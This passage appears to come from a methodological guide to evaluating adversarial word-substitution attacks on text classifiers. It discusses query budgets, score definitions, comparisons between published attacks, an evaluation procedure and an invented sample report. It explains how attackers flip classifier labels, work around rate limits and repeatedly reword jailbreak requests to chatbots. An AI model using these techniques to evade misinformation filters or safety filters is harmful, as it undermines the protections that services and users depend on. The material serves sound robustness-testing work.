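Recording the count lets readers judge whether a better result was worth the extra queries. On propaganda sentences, the genetic algorithm had the highest BODEGA score, 0.49, with an average of 887 queries. BERT-Attack scored 0.46 with 76. The score for one text is:

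BODEGA score = confusion × semantic similarity × character similarity

Confusion is 1 if the label changed and 0 if it did not. A trained model, BLEURT, rates how similar the two texts are in meaning, from 0 to 1. Character similarity is 1 minus the number of single-character edits divided by the length of the longer text. Changing "Despite" to "Given" in the sentence about the Trump administration takes six edits in 131 characters, so its character similarity is 0.95. If the label changed and BLEURT rated the pair at 0.80, the score would be 1 × 0.80 × 0.95 = 0.76. The benchmark averages the scores of all texts, with 0 for each failed attack.

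A BODEGA score can't be converted into post-attack accuracy, because it combines how often the attack succeeds with how little it changes the text. The average confusion score is closer to an attack success rate, but in BODEGA's untargeted tests it counts every change of label, including changes from a wrong label to the right one. The targeted tests use only misinformation that the model labelled correctly, so their confusion score is the attack success rate for that class.

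### The case for small budgets

Ye, Miao and colleagues (2022), in *TextHoaxer*, argue that real systems limit queries as a defense, so an attacker cannot keep querying them. Guo and colleagues add that queries cost money and that sending many similar inputs can expose the attacker. Lv and colleagues also expect security systems to detect heavy querying.

In *LimeAttack*, Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2023) allow 100 queries per text. They justify this number by noting that the free service of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, typically limits users to 200 calls a minute. That limit doesn't cap the total number of queries. An attacker could send 100 queries in 30 seconds and 12,000 in an hour. A particle-swarm attack that needs 20,279 queries, the average that Yoo and colleagues measured for successful attacks on Yelp reviews, would take about an hour and 40 minutes. Attacking 1,000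 reviews would take about 70 days, so the limit would stop someone who wants to alter many texts but not someone with one important message.

The risk of detection is a better reason for a small budget, because a thousand near-copies of one message are easy to notice. Zhu and colleagues concede that an attack with an unlimited query budget shows the most its algorithm can do, but they consider results at low budgets more practical.

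A small query budget doesn't guarantee that a model is safe, because an attacker can prepare in advance. Enhos, Wein and Alfeld (2025), in *Minimizing Queries, Maximizing Impact*, built a dictionary of harmful substitutions from earlier data. Their attack on sentiment classifiers then needed an average of 27.49 queries and succeeded 99.70% of the time.

Even an unprepared attacker can do a lot with 100 queries if the rules allow many changed words. Guo and colleagues attacked BERT on 500 AG News items. Their success rates fit a model that labelled 472 of the items correctly, which gives these post-attack accuracies:

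| Attack | 100 queries | 200 queries | 300 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler (sees scores) | 79.2% | 60.2% | 41.6% |
| Label-only attacks with a random start | 20.8% | 13.2% | 11.6% |

The label-only attacks do much better here, although they get less information from each query. TextFooler uses about 44 queries to rank the words of an average item and then replaces one word at a time. The label-only attacks begin with a random start that replaces many words at once, so a single query can test a heavily altered text.

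The label-only attacks also produce lower-quality rewrites. At 100 queries, successful rewrites from TextHoaxer, one of these attacks, changed 25.4% of the words on average, compared with 6.3% for TextFooler. GPT-4o gave the original label to 73% to 87% of the label-only attacks' rewrites, depending on the method.

Zhu and colleagues tested TextHoaxer on the same task, also against a BERT model and with a budget of 100 queries. Its success rate was 9.8%, whereas Guo and colleagues measured 78.0%. The most likely reason is that Zhu and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if it changed less than 10% of the words. A report that gives the query budget but not the word limit could therefore apply to either result.

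### When a table mixes budgets

*RL-ATTACK* shows how a results table can mislead when its query counts mean different things. Chen and colleagues trained a network to propose replacements, rewarding it when the victim model's confidence in the correct label fell. Their table gives BERT's post-attack accuracy on three textual entailment tests, with the number of queries in brackets.

| Test set | RL-ATTACK | Same attack, untrained | TextFooler | Four label-only attacks |
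|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 2.03% (13) | 5.73% (18) | 4.00% (60) | 1.30% (1,000) |
| MNLI, matched | 0.90% (15) | 3.00% (14) | 9.60% (78) | 2.90% (1,000) |
| MNLI, mismatched | 0.80% (16) | 2.10% (32) | 8.3% (86) | 1.70% (1,000) |

RL-ATTACK appears to match or beat the label-only attacks with about one-seventieth of the queries. But this ratio compares RL-ATTACK's average query counts (13, 15 and 16) with the label-only attacks' budget of 1,000 queries.

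The label-only attacks also didn't need 1,000 queries to reach those accuracies. Ye, Miao and colleagues report the same three figures (1.3%, 2.9% and 1.7%) for every attack they tested, and explain that the random start alone determines them. The attacks use the remaining queries to bring the rewrite closer to the original. On SNLI, for example, TextHoaxer ended with a similarity score of 38.7%, compared with 35.9% for Maheshwary and colleagues' attack.

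RL-ATTACK's query count excludes the queries used in training. Its network learned from the outputs of the same BERT classifier that it later attacked. One pass over SNLI's training set, with a single rewrite per example, would take more than half a million queries, or more than 500 for each of 1,000 test texts. Chen and colleagues consider these training queries a minor concern because they train against models that run offline and take little compute. That is reasonable for an attacker who has a copy of the victim model, but anyone attacking a remote service would have to send those queries to the service or train on a surrogate.

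The search spaces differ as well. RL-ATTACK changes at most three tokens (words, pieces of words or punctuation marks), but a replacement doesn't have to be a synonym. In one example it replaced the full stop after "people" with the letter g, giving "peopleg", a change TextFooler could not have made. Even the untrained version of RL-ATTACK beats TextFooler on both MNLI tests, so much of RL-ATTACK's advantage there probably comes from its looser rules.

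Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison with label-only attacks is not like for like, but they also claim in their abstract that the attack reduces accuracy to 2% within 20 queries. The averages don't establish this, because an average of 13 queries is possible even if many attacks needed more than 20. For a ten-token sentence, the attack could use 131 queries: 1 on the original, 10 on the ranking and 120 on replacements (40 candidates at each of three positions). To support the claim, they would have to rerun the attack with a cap of 20 queries or read the accuracy at 20 queries from a log.

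Query counts are also hard to compare when one attack has access to the model's internals. *WADBERT*, a 2026 paper on detecting malicious web requests, includes a gradient-based attack and cautions against comparing that attack's query count directly with the budgets of black-box attacks.

### Matching the budget to the purpose

For a worst-case test, the evaluator should set no query cap and combine several search methods, but must stop any search that would otherwise run indefinitely, preferably after the accuracy curve has levelled off. Yoo and colleagues recommend beam search or particle swarm optimisation when time allows, and ranked greedy search for long texts or when time is short.

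To compare defences, the evaluator should use the same set of budgets for every model, including one large enough for the attack to finish. A cap that grows with the text, like the one Li, Xu and colleagues use, is better than a fixed one, which may be too small even to rank the words of a long review. A ranked greedy attack on a 44-word item with 50 candidates per word needs up to 2,245 queries to finish, slightly more than the 2,200 that Li, Xu and colleagues allow.

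The defences should also have equally little information about the attack. When Li, Xu and colleagues gave three defences the attacker's synonym list during training, accuracy on AG News after a TextFooler attack rose from 31.8% to 46.6% for SAFER, from 28.7% to 44.9% for DNE and from 28.2% to 39.0% for ASCC. They recommend assuming that the defender doesn't have the list, since nobody can control which synonyms an attacker uses.

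An evaluator who wants to estimate the risk to a particular service can work out the budget from its limits:

queries per text = calls allowed per minute × minutes available × number of accounts / number of texts

A spammer with one account limited to 200 calls a minute can make 12,000 queries in an hour for a single message, or 12 each for 1,000 messages. The evaluator reads the accuracy at that budget from the curve, using an attack that relies on the information the service reveals. If the service monitors for repeated messages, its operators may know how many near-copies an account can send before they block it, and that number may be the real budget. The evaluator should also test an attack prepared on a surrogate model or with a dictionary.

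A capped result of this kind applies to the model and the service together. If the operators later raise the limit or publish the model, the capped result no longer holds, but the uncapped result for the same attack still does.

None of this applies straightforwardly to chatbots that write open-ended answers. An attack on a language model that only chooses a label can run out of synonyms, but someone seeking a harmful answer can word the request in unlimited ways, and a model that has refused 100 versions may comply with the next. Evaluators therefore report the share of requests for which at least one attempt succeeds within a stated number of attempts.

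If an evaluator makes n independent attempts at a request and c of them succeed, the chance that a random selection of k attempts includes a success is:

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts out of n. With 2 successes in 100 attempts, the chance of at least one success is 2% for one attempt and about 19% for ten. The formula doesn't work for an attacker who learns from each refusal, because later attempts then depend on earlier ones.

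### A procedure for word-substitution attacks

1. **State the purpose and the attacker's access.** Decide whether the attacker sees labels or scores, and whether the result should describe the model alone or the model behind a service's limits.
2. **Fix the search space.** Choose the word source, the number of candidates, the similarity thresholds and the largest share of words that may change. Make the similarity check compare each rewrite with the original text.
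3. **Draw a random sample.** Run the model on it before the attack and record N, the number of texts, and C, the number it labels correctly.
4. **Check the model's answers.** Look for extreme confidences and rescale them if necessary. If the model answers partly at random, re-test every apparent success during the search.
5. **Run a ranked greedy attack with no cap.** Log the query at which each label first becomes wrong and the query at which each failed attack ends.
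6. **Run at least one different kind of search.** Keep the search space the same and record every limit, including population size and number of rounds.
7. **Combine the results text by text.** For each surviving text, note whether each search ran out of candidates, reached its query cap or hit another limit.
8. **Plot accuracy against the budget.** If an attack plans around its budget, run it separately at each one.
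9. **Ask people to label a random sample of the successful rewrites.** Use their answers to calculate the adjusted accuracy.
10. **Count the preparation.** Report any queries used to train the attack, build a dictionary or attack earlier texts.

### A sample report

The figures below are invented, but they fit together as real ones should. The victim model sorts news items into four topics.

| Item | Entry |
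|---|---|
| Purpose | Worst-case test of the model alone |
| Attacker's access | Confidence scores; no gradients |
| Sample | 1,000 items drawn at random from the test set |
| Pre-attack accuracy | 94.5% (945 of 1,000) |
| Post-attack accuracy, all searches combined | 13.9% (139 of 1,000); 95% interval ±2.1 points |
| Attack success rate | 85.3% (806 of 945) |
| Search space | Up to 50 embedding neighbours per word; same part of speech; word similarity at least 0.8 and sentence similarity at least 0.9, both measured against the original; at most 30% of words changed |
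| Search 1 | Greedy, ranked by deletion; no cap; 19.3% accuracy |
| Search 2 | Beam search, width 8; cap of 20,000 queries per text; 15.5% accuracy |
| Search 3 | Particle swarm; population 60, at most 20 rounds; no query cap; 16.4% accuracy |
| How search 1 ended on its 193 survivors | Out of candidates: 193 |
| How search 2 ended on its 155 survivors | Out of candidates: 120 (77%); query cap: 35 (23%) |
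| How search 3 ended on its 164 survivors | Round limit: 164 |
| Accuracy by budget, search 1 | 50 queries: 92.9%; 100: 81.0%; 300: 43.5%; 1,000: 20.1%; no cap: 19.3% |
| Query counting | Repeated texts not counted; no queries used in preparation |
| Confidence check | After temperature scaling, accuracy under search 1 changed by 0.2 points |
| Randomness check | The model gave the same wrong label again for all 806 successful rewrites |
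| Label check | Raters gave the original label to 150 of 200 successful rewrites (75%) |
| Adjusted accuracy | About 34%; 95% interval from the label check, roughly 29% to 39% |

The three searches together leave 139 texts correct, 16 fewer than beam search alone, because the other two searches flipped some texts that beam search did not. The clearest way to look for more flips is to raise the query cap on beam search. This could flip some of the 35 texts on which it ran out of queries, although the other searches may have already flipped some of them.

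An evaluator with room for only one sentence could write: "Accuracy on 1,000 news items fell from 94.5% to 13.9% when any of three searches could change up to 30% of the words; one search was limited to 20,000 queries per text, and raters judged 75% of a sample of the successful rewrites valid."
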